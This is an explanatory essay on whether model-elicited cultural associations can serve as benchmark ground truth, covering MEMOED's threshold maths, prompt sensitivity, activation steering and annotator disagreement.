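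Another case is the hijab, a headscarf that Muslim women wear in many countries. MEMOED ties it to Iran alone, although OLMo-7B also generated it for Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Pakistan, Indonesia and Egypt. In documents that mention the hijab along with both Iran and Saudi Arabia, typical topics include women's rights, government and politics. This suggests that the link comes largely from political coverage of Iran, and less from where the garment began or where most of its wearers live. Iran wasn't one of the eight cultures in the human check, so no Iranian was asked about the hijab.

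MEMOED classifies biryani as memorized for India. The model gave biryani second most often for Pakistan, and also gave it for Bangladesh, Singapore and Iran, all of which MEMOED counts as generalizations from India. An Indian annotator would probably agree, correctly, that biryani is emblematic of India. But there were no Pakistani annotators, so the check couldn't have shown that Pakistanis also consider it theirs.

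The paper includes a disclaimer that its findings reflect OLMo-7B's training data and may not reflect real-world conditions. The results for hijab and biryani are valuable as facts about a model and its training text, but they would be misleading if a benchmark maker copied "hijab: Iran" into an answer key.

### Why the threshold disfavours shared items

The z-score makes such a key especially risky for shared items, for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the text. Suppose a model generates a dish for N cultures. The training text links it equally strongly to k of them, each with a contribution score of s, and not at all to the rest, which score zero. The mean score is then ks/N, and the population standard deviation is s√(k(N − k))/N. For each culture that shares the dish:

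z = (s − ks/N) / (s√(k(N − k))/N) = √((N − k)/k)

The strength of the link, s, cancels out. All that matters is how many cultures share the dish and for how many the model generated it. With ten cultures and one owner, z is √(9/1) = 3, which passes the threshold of 2.6. With ten cultures and two equal owners, z is √(8/2) = 2 for each, and both fail. The dish then counts as memorized for nobody, even if every document about it concerns one of the two. (Using the sample standard deviation instead gives 2.85 and 1.90, with the same outcome.)

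Solving for N shows that equal owners can pass only if they make up less than about 13% of the cultures.

| Cultures that share the item equally | Fewest cultures the model must generate it for |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 39 |

If a dish belongs equally to five cultures, as chak-chak does in BORSCH, the model would have to generate it for at least 34 cultures with no link to it before any of the five could pass. A dish's own cultures therefore qualify more easily when the model generates the dish more indiscriminately.

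An item generated for six or seven cultures also can't count as memorized for any of them, because the highest possible z-scores, √5 = 2.24 and √6 = 2.45, are below the threshold. For five cultures, the special rule applies, and the item is assigned to the culture with the highest score, however small its lead. A shared dish can therefore be assigned to one culture or to none, depending on whether the model happened to mention it for a sixth.

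Real scores are rarely equal, but unequal scores also tend to assign an item to only one culture. Suppose a model generates a rice dish for twelve cultures, with contribution scores of 0.06 for India, 0.04 for Pakistan and zero for the other ten. India's z-score is 2.7 and Pakistan's is 1.7. Only India's passes the threshold, so the dish counts as memorized for India alone, even though Pakistan has two thirds as much support in the text. The actual result for biryani fits this pattern, but we would need the underlying scores to tell whether the threshold caused it.

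Li and colleagues also tried a threshold of 2, which an item shared equally by two of ten cultures would just pass. Agreement with the annotators on clothing barely changed, from 0.845 to 0.840, and they concluded that the extra items were mostly not emblematic. A high threshold suits their purpose of finding items that stand out for one culture, but it is a poor way to find out whether several cultures have a claim to an item.

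### The same model, asked differently

Changing the model's sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words, made little difference to MEMOED's results. The items overlapped by more than 90% in all four variations. But the wording of the prompts stayed the same, and several other studies have found that rewording the prompt or changing the task can greatly alter the answer.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, showed models a picture, such as a thermometer, along with a conversation containing clues to the user's country. A French user might mention a French shop or write a phone number the French way. With one clue, models asked to name the user's country were right about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. But when they had to read the temperature for the same user, they often chose the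 wrong unit. Instructing them to work out the user's background first closed most of the gap, at least for the larger models. They evidently had both pieces of information, the country and its units, but didn't combine them unless told to. (Researchers have found a similar gap between prompts that name a culture and prompts that only hint at it.)

With no clues, the models usually declined to guess a country. When they did guess, they most often named the United States, and one version of Qwen did so 94% of the time. But they mostly gave temperatures and distances in metric units, which Americans don't generally use. The culture these models appear to assume by default therefore depends on the task.

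Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, used another method and also found a default close to the United States. For their benchmark, they asked three open models for advice about social situations in 75 countries, such as whether to open a present in front of the guest who brought it. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the documented customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than it matched the customs of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. They also measured how far naming a country shifted the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Naming the United States shifted them least in all three models, as if the prompt had already mentioned it.

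The question format also affected accuracy. When told the country, the models picked the right custom from two options 76% to 87% of the time, but their advice matched the custom only 58% to 75% of the time when they answered in their own words. Adding a false statement about the local custom to the prompt lowered the accuracy of that advice by 32 to 47 percentage points. These results concern norms rather than items, but a benchmark maker who asks a model "Is this Ukrainian soup from Russia?" should expect the wording to affect the reply.

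A direct question and a creative task can also bring out different associations. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about whether men or women usually do various jobs and chores. When general-purpose models were asked the same questions, their answers matched the survey closely (a correlation of 0.81). When the models wrote scripts about people in those roles, most of the models shifted towards male characters, particularly in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. Both results are facts about the models, and neither is obviously the better measure of what a model associates with a role.

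The best-known evidence that models' answers are unstable comes from opinion surveys. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, for instance by reversing the order of the options. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. They also asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries, and it appeared to value some nationalities above others when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time when it could.

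In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve models ten questions on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust. They placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which positions countries by their values along two axes. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by only 0.1 map units but another by 2.4, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. In 49 of 117 cases, a model's variation across rewordings and repeated runs was larger than the differences between models. That comparison is a little harsh, since a fairly steady model will fail it whenever all the models give similar answers, but the shifts on the map don't have this problem.

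Both studies test survey values, not items, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to dishes or garments. A model's associations with famous emblems are probably much steadier, because a great many documents connect the kimono with Japan, while there is no single correct answer to learn about whether abortion is justifiable. Khan and colleagues' finding about the neutral option suggests an experiment with shared items. A benchmark maker could ask a model which country tea is most associated with, once with four countries as options and once with "several of these equally" added as a fifth, and count how often the model still picks a single country.

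The closest large test concerns inventions, which countries dispute much as they do dishes. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 contested inventions and discoveries in twelve languages and collected 75,896 answers. Asking in the language associated with a claimant raised by about 80% the odds that the model would name that person, which would turn a 50% chance into 64%. Some differences were much larger. Alexander Popov, whom Russia celebrates as the inventor of radio, appeared in 85% of the answers in Russian and about half of those in other languages. Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, appeared 19 percentage points more often in Chinese answers.

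Marconi, Bell and the Wright brothers appeared in nearly every answer, whatever the language. If the same holds for dishes, labels elicited from models will be stable for the most famous claimants and unstable for the less famous ones, where a benchmark maker is most likely to need help. However, the models often named someone without giving them the credit. Only 4.6% of the answers presented the matter as settled, with no mention of a rival. A benchmark maker who reduced each answer to a single name would lose the disputes mentioned in the other 95%.

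## Can associations produced by steering a model count as ground truth?

If rewording a question can change which country a model names, a benchmark maker might keep the question fixed and use activation steering, which changes the model's internal state. While the model writes, researchers shift the numbers it is computing in a direction they have linked to one culture. If a model steered towards Türkiye offers a recipe for lentil soup, the link between lentil soup and Türkiye is a steered association.

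Anyone who stores that association as a reference label assumes that the direction represents Türkiye rather than something close to it, and that what the model writes when steered with it belongs to the country.

### A difference of means

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers (42 in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model from 2024). Each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations.

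To find a direction for Türkiye, researchers can run the model on many questions that begin "I live in Turkey", and then on the same questions without that sentence. They pick a layer, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the country) − (mean activation without it)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, which leaves the average effect of naming the country. The result, v, is the steering vector. When the model later answers a question that names no country, the researchers add the vector to its activations, h:

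h′ = h + αv

The researchers choose the strength, α. Suppose activations had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) for prompts that name Türkiye and (1, 2) for prompts that don't. The steering vector is the difference, (2, −1). At a strength of 1, an activation of (1, 2) moves to (3, 1), the average for prompts that name Türkiye. At a strength of 2, it moves to (5, 0), twice as far as naming the country would move it on average. A negative strength moves it in the opposite direction.

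### The colour of a pumpkin

Japanese speakers of English often say that pumpkins are green, because most pumpkins in Japan are. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is in Japan. The model had the information, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it.

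The researchers call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. An explicit cue names the country, while an implicit cue only suggests it, in this case through the language:

gap = P(local answer | country named, question in English) − P(local answer | question in the local language, no country named)

Gemma-2-9B gave the local answer 35 percentage points more often when the country was named than when it wasn't. This gap was 22 points for a larger Gemma model, above 10 for most models, and as high as 68 for one small multilingual model in Bengali. Putting a single local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", in front of the question greatly reduced the gap.

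These figures come from about 12,000 two-option questions on Bangladesh, France, Russia, Türkiye and the United States. A typical question is whether the user most likely lives in Chicago or Istanbul. The labels for cities come from Wikipedia's population lists, and most labels for names from a website that reports official statistics. The website had no Bangladeshi names, so GPT-4o supplied them. Other questions came from OpenAI's o1-preview, and the rest from CulturalBench, whose labels people had voted on.

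Veselovsky and colleagues count a question in Bengali as Bangladeshi, although tens of millions of Bengali speakers live in India. They acknowledge that language is a noisy sign of culture. For an Indian user asking in Bengali, some answers that aren't localized to Bangladesh would be better than ones that are.

### One vector, many tasks

Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to close the gap by steering Gemma-2-9B. They computed one set of vectors only from questions about people's names and applied it to everything else.

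| Questions | No country named | Steered with the names vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 61% | 75% | 91% |
| Cities | 43% | 67% | 100% |
| Written by o1-preview | 56% | 64% | 79% |
| CulturalBench | 75% | 77% | 86% |

The percentages are the shares of answers that matched the local label. A vector computed from questions about names also improved answers about cities, food and customs, so it must capture something more general than names. Vectors computed from English prompts also worked on questions in the other languages.

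Even so, naming the country worked better than steering in all four groups. On CulturalBench, steering gained only two points. A benchmark maker who wants the most accurate labels from this model would do better to name the country.

The researchers also averaged the vectors of the other countries and applied the result to a country they had left out. This "universal" vector also helped, but perhaps only by steering the model away from the American option. For questions about the United States, the best strength was −2, so the vector worked in reverse. To check, they repeated the test with five options, each from a different country. Ruling out the American option and guessing among the other four would give a score of 25%. The share of local answers rose from 29% to 57% for Russia, far more than avoiding the American option could explain, but only from 23% to 29% for France.

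When the steered model wrote freely, its text sometimes didn't match the culture the researchers had chosen. Asked for a traditional dance, the model steered towards Türkiye described the dabke, which it attributed to the Levant (Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine). Steered towards Bangladesh, it described Bharatanatyam, a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. Steered towards Russia, it gave a recipe for borscht and called it Ukrainian. Russians eat borscht too, but labelling Bharatanatyam as Bangladeshi in origin would be wrong. Steering towards France and the United States did produce the cancan and the square dance. These are single examples and don't give an error rate.

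Such results may arise because the vector is built by comparison with prompts that name no country, for which models tend to default to an American or at least English-speaking setting. The comparison therefore tends to cancel out what Türkiye shares with the United States, but not what it shares with Syria.

A vector's effect on a model's behaviour doesn't establish what the vector represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors pointing in quite different directions can change a model's behaviour in the same way. The experiments covered two models and five traits, none of them a national culture, but the difficulty applies to any vector when the only evidence for what it represents is that it produces the expected answers.

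### Cultural Embeddings

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds its steering vectors from smaller parts that people can inspect. A single number in a model's activations usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on those activations, rewrites them as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. In the best-performing setup, the list has about 16,000 entries per layer. Each entry is called a feature, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as olive oil.

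The method has five steps.

1. The researchers feed the model statements about 22 countries, each labelled with its country. For every feature, they record the highest activation anywhere in the statement.
2. They calculate how much each feature reveals about the country label, and keep the most informative features until these account for a tenth of the total information.
3. They average the selected features over all of a country's statements. This average is the country's prototype, its "Cultural Embedding".
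4. They subtract the average prototype of the other 21 countries.
5. They translate the difference back into ordinary activations and add it to the model's own, at a chosen strength.

The second step uses mutual information:

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))]

Here a is a feature's activation, c is a country, and the sum covers every combination of the two. If statements about all countries activate a feature equally, P(a, c) equals P(a) P(c), the logarithm is zero, and knowing the feature's activation doesn't help identify the country. If only statements about Japan activate it, knowing its activation reduces the uncertainty about the country.

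The researchers tested the vectors on creative prompts such as "Write a product review for an imaginary gadget." They compared text from the steered model, whose prompt named no country, with text from the unsteered model, whose prompt included a line such as "I am from India." Two LLM judges decided which text was more faithful to the target culture, and disagreements counted as ties. On Gemma-2-9B, the steered text won 48% of the comparisons and lost 24%. The judges also rated how rare the cultural details were, and on rarity the steered text won 53% and lost 17%. When the model was both steered and told the country, its text won 55% of the faithfulness comparisons against text from the model that was only told the country.

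The results varied widely by country. Steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost 3, while steering towards Egypt won 5 and lost 11.

The 48% is probably somewhat too favorable to steering. For each country, the researchers tried four steering strengths and chose the weakest one at which the text stayed fluent and had a higher average faithfulness score than the prompted text. The judges' scores therefore helped select the steered text that the judges then compared with the prompted text. The prompts also matter. Someone from Thailand who asks for an explanation of gravity may not want temples in it, but a plain explanation would get a low score for faithfulness to Thai culture.

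### What happens to tea

The fourth step, subtracting the other countries' average, strongly affects shared items. Khanuja and colleagues found a feature for tea that was active for 18 of their 22 countries. Suppose its average activation is 5 for each of those 18 countries, including Türkiye, and zero for the other four. Suppose also that a feature for oil wrestling, a traditional Turkish sport, has an activation of 2 for Türkiye and zero for every other country.

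| Feature | Türkiye | Average of the other 21 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 5 | 17 × 5 / 21 = 4.05 | 0.95 |
| Oil wrestling | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Breakfast | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the Turkish prototype, tea is two and a half times as strong as oil wrestling before the subtraction and less than half as strong afterwards. If m of the other 21 countries have a feature as strongly as the target country does and the rest don't have it, the subtraction leaves 1 − m/21 of the feature's strength, which is 19% for tea. Breakfast would be excluded before the subtraction, because a feature with the same activation everywhere carries no information about the country.

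The difference can also be negative. If a country's tea activation were 3 and the others averaged 4, steering towards that country would push the model away from tea, even if people there drank it every day.

In the real data, the tea feature was strongest for England, China and Türkiye, so more of it would remain for them than in this example. But the method will always give more weight to what sets a country apart than to what is common there. People in Türkiye drink more tea per head than those in any other country, yet a model steered towards Türkiye might still write about wrestlers. This is useful for making a text recognisably Turkish, but labels produced this way would leave out much of what people in the country eat, drink and do, just as MEMOED's threshold leaves out shared dishes.

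The source material is skewed in the same direction even before any subtraction. CANDLE ranks customs lower when many countries share them, and the instructions for the additional statements specified lesser-known facts and excluded famous ones.

Khanuja and colleagues also use the prototypes to find the country that a text most resembles. In their example, which uses invented numbers, the text "A warm cup of tea" is closest to the United Kingdom, although Japanese statements also activate the tea feature. The calculation is correct, but it assigns tea to a country without anyone having specified what "belonging" to a country means.

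### Where the labels come from

Building a steering vector for Egypt requires deciding which statements are about Egypt. In Khanuja and colleagues' study, software made nearly all of these decisions.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which web statements go with a country (100 per country) | CANDLE, starting from sentences that mention the country |
| What else is true of the country (100 more statements) | GPT-4.1, which the researchers told which country to write about |
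| Whether GPT-4.1's statements are faithful to the culture | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| What each feature means | Automated descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features |
| Whether the steered text is faithful and its details rare | Two LLM judges |

People wrote the web pages that CANDLE searched, and the researchers read some of its output. They found many trivial facts, such as the maple leaf on the Canadian flag, so they added statements from GPT-4.1. But nobody from any of the 22 countries confirmed that a statement was true there, or that a steered text was faithful. Gemini's check removed only 66 of the 4,400 statements.

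Automated descriptions of the features show that some fit their countries only loosely. One of the early-layer features most associated with South Korea is described as "Chinese people and culture", and one of Thailand's is described as "African countries and geography". Russia's most distinctive late-layer features concern sanctions and international relations, which Khanuja and colleagues reasonably attribute to how the training text presents Russia. Like the link MEMOED found between the hijab and Iran, this association reflects the training text, and few Russians would name sanctions as part of their culture.

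The list of countries also includes the United Kingdom and two of its parts, England and Scotland, as separate labels. A statement about scones could plausibly belong to any of the three. When the target is the United Kingdom, England and Scotland are among the "other" countries, so the method subtracts a little of what is English or Scottish from the British association. With no country in the prompt, 26.9% of the model's texts were closest to the United Kingdom and 33.1% to the United States. The British share excludes texts closest to England or Scotland, so it would be higher under a single label, and nothing in the model determines whether one label or three is right.

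The judges' scores for one Egyptian example show why human readers would be useful. The prompt asked for a short story about a boy and his kite. When it named Egypt, the unsteered model wrote about Youssef, whose grandfather gave him the kite, and the judges gave the story 5 out of 10 for faithfulness. With steering added, the model wrote about Ka-Ra, whose wooden kite bore hieroglyphs and an image of the god Horus, and the judges gave that story 6. Readers in Cairo might well have preferred the first story, because Youssef is an ordinary name in Egypt today and Ka-Ra sounds like a stereotyped ancient Egyptian one.

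### What steering may reveal

A steering vector contains no sentences, so if a model steered towards Thailand describes offerings of sticky rice and lotus flowers, which it left out when told that the user was Thai, the details must come from the model itself. Khanuja and colleagues found some of the largest improvements for countries such as Thailand, Greece and South Korea, whose cultures hardly appeared in the model's texts when the prompt named no country. They conclude that models often have cultural knowledge that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

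Arif and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, using a different intervention. Their benchmark takes its documented customs from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on social norms. To find out why false statements about these customs misled the models, the researchers separated the questions a model answered correctly when given only the country from those it got wrong. They then cut the model's internal connections to the words of the false statement, so that it couldn't use the statement while answering.

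| Share of answers that match the documented custom | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Model knew the custom, false statement present | 25.5% | 17.6% |
| Model knew the custom, false statement blocked | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| Model didn't know the custom, false statement present | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Model didn't know the custom, false statement blocked | 13.9% | 25.8% |

Blocking the statement mostly restored correct answers that the model could already give and seldom produced ones that it couldn't. So a model can have a correct answer that its output doesn't show, and an intervention can recover it. Without the Cultural Atlas to compare with, the researchers would have known that the intervention changed the answers, but not that it made them more accurate.

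Steering for rare details has no such check. A judge who rates how obscure a custom sounds can't distinguish a little-known festival from an invented one, and both would raise the rarity score. Steering was also compared with a very simple prompt, "I am from Thailand". A prompt that asked for little-known customs might have brought out many of the same details. Khanuja and colleagues used such a prompt to get their additional statements, although from GPT-4.1, a much more capable model than Gemma-2-9B.

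Steering can also improve one kind of answer while damaging another. In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on a smaller Gemma model with questions about 15 cultures. When the prompt named a Portuguese-speaking country, a difference-of-means vector raised multiple-choice accuracy from 26% to 43% but lowered the average score for answers in the model's own words from 5.8 to 2.6 out of 10. A benchmark maker who saw only the multiple-choice results would have missed this drop. The researchers suggest that a single averaged direction is too crude for longer texts.

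Bounhar and colleagues get better results with vectors they train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Gemini generated the answers, and the researchers then filtered and curated them. A vector trained this way moves the smaller model towards Gemini's answers, and the test gives higher scores for matching them. The steered associations would be largely those elicited from Gemini, so using them as labels would be circular for the same reason.

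### Steering towards a survey

People's own answers are a better standard for values than another model's. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) compares steered models with the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions. The paper turns ten survey topics into 600 two-option dilemmas. In one dilemma about the importance of religion, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan.

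They don't rely on what the model writes. They take the scores (logits) that it gives to the letters "A" and "B" just before answering, and convert them into a probability:

P = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

Here z₊ is the score for the more secular or self-expressive option and z₋ is the score for its opposite. The averages place the model on the Inglehart-Welzel map, where each country also has a position based on its survey answers. The steering vector is the average difference between activations for opposite choices in the same dilemmas, so it contains no information about any country. The most successful versions add a written profile of a person from the target country.

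On dilemmas set aside for testing, one such version reduced a small Qwen model's distance from Mexico from 3.81 map units to 0.59, and its distance from Vietnam from 2.97 to 0.30. It reduced a Llama model's distance from India only from 2.45 to 1.86. A Gemma model's shift towards Denmark was small enough to be due to chance.

This result is evidence that steering can bring a model's answers closer to people's, but it adds no evidence about Mexico, because the researchers used Mexico's survey position to choose the steering strength. They tried a range of strengths on other dilemmas and kept the one that brought the model closest to that position. They also wrote the profiles from survey data. The result reproduces a position that was already known, and the researchers would have had no target for a country without a survey.

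Some of the profiles also seem to be wrong. The Danish one describes its subject as "Not very happy" and the Mexican one as "Not at all happy", though people in both countries usually report high happiness in such surveys. Someone probably read the scale backwards. The Qwen model still landed close to Mexico with this profile, so a model can be near Mexico on the map and still give individual answers that few Mexicans would give.

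The two axes were hard to separate as well. When the researchers steered without a profile, a shift along one axis came with a shift 0.72 to 0.81 times as large along the other. Some of this may be realistic, since the axes are also correlated across countries (0.47). But someone who steers a model to give more religious answers could unintentionally change its answers about trust or petitions.

Dang and colleagues asked 65 Vietnamese respondents both the original survey questions and matching dilemmas. The two sets of answers were significantly correlated for six of the ten topics, though the correlation for trust was negative. This comparison tests whether the dilemmas measure the same values as the survey, not whether a steered model answers as Vietnamese people would. The researchers also warn that treating national averages as ground truth "fixes a partial view as the reference".

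A comparable test for dishes, dances and customs would need answers from people that hadn't been used to build the vector or choose its strength. Suppose researchers steered a model towards Thailand and collected 300 customs that it mentioned only when steered, not when prompted. They could mix these with invented customs and customs from Cambodia and Laos, then ask people in several Thai provinces which ones are practised where they live. If the respondents recognised nine in ten of the steered customs and hardly any of the invented ones, steering would have proved reliable for finding Thai practices. Another custom produced with the same model and vector would then probably be genuine, even if nobody had checked it.

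Even if people in Thailand recognised a custom, it might not be exclusively Thai, so the researchers would have to ask people in Cambodia and Laos too. A custom's absence from the steered text would be poor evidence that Thais don't practise it, because subtracting the other countries' average tends to remove whatever Thailand shares with them.

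## When annotators disagree, is one of them wrong?

Some labels can be checked only by asking people, who often disagree. A benchmark maker can store the majority's answer, which treats everyone else as mistaken, or drop the question, which treats it as faulty. Either choice can be right, depending on why people disagreed.

Suppose two people from the same country disagree about whether a dinner guest should leave some food on the plate. They might disagree for at least four reasons.

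| Source of disagreement | In the example | Evidence for it | Is anyone wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | One person clicked the wrong button | The same person answers differently on a second try | Yes |
| Unclear question | One imagined a family dinner, the other a banquet | The answers converge once the question names the occasion | No |
| Different knowledge | One has never been to a banquet and doesn't know that hosts there refill empty plates | The answers converge once both people know this | Yes, about the custom |
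| Different norms | Both know the custom, but one finds it polite and the other wasteful | The answers stay apart after all these checks | Not necessarily |

Different norms are the hardest of the four to establish, because the evidence for them is mostly that the other explanations have failed.

Mistakes alone can produce a lot of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two people with identical views who were that inconsistent, independently of each other, would also disagree on about 25% of the items. So disagreement between two people is evidence of different views only to the extent that they disagree with each other more often than each contradicts their own earlier answers.

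What counts as a mistake also depends on the instructions. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) examines disagreements over whether names in a text refer to places, organisations or something else, and attributes 41.5% of them to annotator error. Most of these errors involved the names of two sports clubs joined by a hyphen, such as "Vejle-Ikast". But many of the other answers that broke the Bavarian instructions would have been acceptable under some versions of the English ones. If someone is on the way to Edeka, a German supermarket chain, the name can reasonably count as a place or as a company. The assessors found it hardest to tell whether an annotator lacked knowledge or the text lacked context.

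A consistent pattern of disagreement is evidence that annotators aren't just making random slips. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports that when people judged how two sentences relate, certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed. The paper concludes that they interpreted the sentences in systematically different ways. That seems right, but systematic disagreement isn't always legitimate. People from elsewhere in the United Kingdom often couldn't answer CulturalBench's questions about Welsh customs because they didn't know the customs, not because they had a different view of Wales. A whole group can also misread an instruction in the same way.

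### Agreement on the culture, disagreement on the rating

Voir Dire does more than most studies to rule out the simpler explanations for disagreement. Lee and colleagues recruited five American and five Chinese annotators and used 626 images, half of American scenes and half of Chinese ones. The images show food and drink (294), clothing and people (128), and architecture and symbols (204). Each American image has a Chinese counterpart on the same subject, such as a festive meal. An image generator made them all with matched lighting and composition, so that the two pictures in a pair would differ only in their cultural cues.

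The annotators answered four questions about each image on five-point scales. The first was a judgement, such as how appropriate or desirable something in the picture was. They also rated how Chinese or American the image was, how subjective the first question was, and how likely someone from the other culture would be to understand the reason for their answer.

| | American pool | Chinese pool |
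|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the pool on the first question (alpha) | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Average placement of American images, from −2 (Chinese) to +2 (American) | +1.61 | +1.70 |
| Average placement of Chinese images on the same scale | −1.51 | −1.68 |
| Average rating of American images minus that of Chinese images | +2.20 | −0.85 |

By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one above 0.667 supports tentative ones. Each pool was therefore fairly consistent. But the two pools' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. For Chinese food, the gap was 2.89 points out of a possible 4.

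The overall correlation seems to be negative because each pool preferred its own country's images. Within single groups of images, such as Chinese food, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, so the pools' rankings of similar pictures were weakly related, not opposite. The pools also gave those pictures higher or lower scores overall.

Random mistakes can't explain the disagreement between the pools, because they would also have lowered agreement within each pool. Both pools recognised what they were looking at, since they placed the images in the same cultures. Both considered nearly nine in ten of the questions subjective. Lee and colleagues conclude that the pools disagreed about evaluation.

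Some of that disagreement could still come from different knowledge. Lee and colleagues give the example of convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality and Chinese people with fresh, reliable meals. An American who rates such a meal 2 may have different standards, or may not know that the shop sells fresh food. Either could be true even if the American recognises the picture as Chinese. The Chinese annotators rated the chance that an outsider would understand their reasons at 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the Americans. The researchers could test whether knowledge explains the disagreement by telling both groups when the food was cooked and asking them to rate the meal again.

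Suppose all the American annotators give the meal a 2 and all the Chinese annotators give it a 5. Whatever the reason for the difference, a single label for both pools would be misleading.

| Pool of ten | Mean rating | Majority rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Americans, 3 Chinese | 2.9 | 2 |
| 5 Americans, 5 Chinese | 3.5 | None |
| 3 Americans, 7 Chinese | 4.1 | 5 |

The majority rating switches from 2 to 5 although nobody has changed their mind. The mean ratings don't match any annotator's opinion. Alpha for the mixed pool would be low, and a researcher who saw only that number might suspect that the annotators were careless and discard the item.

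By contrast, pooling the answers about which culture an image shows would have done little harm. So the same ten people can supply a single label for one question about a picture but not for another. However, the researchers had made agreement about culture more likely by excluding things that both cultures had absorbed, such as instant noodles in a cup, when they wrote the questions. They didn't test whether the two pools would agree about shared items such as tea. When the researchers repeated the study with 60 real photographs, the pools placed only 80% of them on the same side of the scale. Their evaluations were again almost uncorrelated (0.06), so the generated images hadn't caused the disagreement.

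### Which pool does a model agree with?

Lee and colleagues also had six models rate the images, three from American companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). Each model rated every image under ten prompts, including eight with instructions to answer as an American or as a Chinese person.

| Images | Average distance from the American pool | Average distance from the Chinese pool |
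|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The models, including the American ones, seem to agree more with the Chinese annotators than with the American annotators about China, probably mainly because the models rarely give low ratings. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were 1 or 2, depending on the model. The American pool rated 213 images at 2 or below, and the models went that low on those images only 10% to 24% of the time. The Chinese pool rated 174 of the 213 above 2, so a judge that rarely gives low ratings ends up closer to the Chinese pool. If the Americans give a meal a 2 and the Chinese annotators give it a 5, a judge that gives everything a 4 is two points from the American rating and one from the Chinese rating, even though its ratings contain no information about China.

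Lee and colleagues argue that the models also default to one culture's norms. Their evidence is that most models still leaned towards the Chinese pool on Chinese images when told to answer as an American. But even with the most effective of these prompts, the models gave low ratings to at most 27% of the images that the Americans had rated low, so some of the remaining lean could come from the same tendency to avoid the bottom of the scale.

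Showing the models five rated examples, one for each point on the scale, didn't help. They gave more 5s but not more 1s or 2s, and it hardly mattered whether Americans or Chinese people had rated the examples. The model's country of origin made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

A researcher would probably approve these judges for Chinese scenes after comparing them only with the Chinese pool, but would not after comparing them only with the American pool. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each pool separately.

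The study can't establish how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because Lee and colleagues chose questions on which the two cultures could plausibly differ and dropped those on which trial ratings converged, such as whether a navy suit is appropriate for a law firm. Even then, both pools gave high ratings to 227 images and low ratings to 39. The researchers acknowledge that the direction of the models' lean also depends on the selection. If the Americans had given the higher ratings on most of the disputed items, the same models might have appeared to favour American norms. The alphas describe five people per country, all young, familiar with both cultures and recruited through university groups, and a different group, such as five Chinese farmers, might agree with one another just as closely but give different ratings.

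### "Arabic" or "Algerian"?

Identifying the culture in an image is harder when the possible answers overlap. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) studies whether image generators follow the language of a prompt or its meaning. For example, if someone asks in Finnish for a photo of a German person, the result may look German or Finnish. The paper introduces an automatic score to measure this and compares the score with human judgement.

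Three annotators, with Chinese, German and Indian backgrounds, looked at 450 generated images. For each one they chose the best match among five cultures: the one the prompt named, one associated with the prompt's language, and three picked at random. The majority answer became the label.

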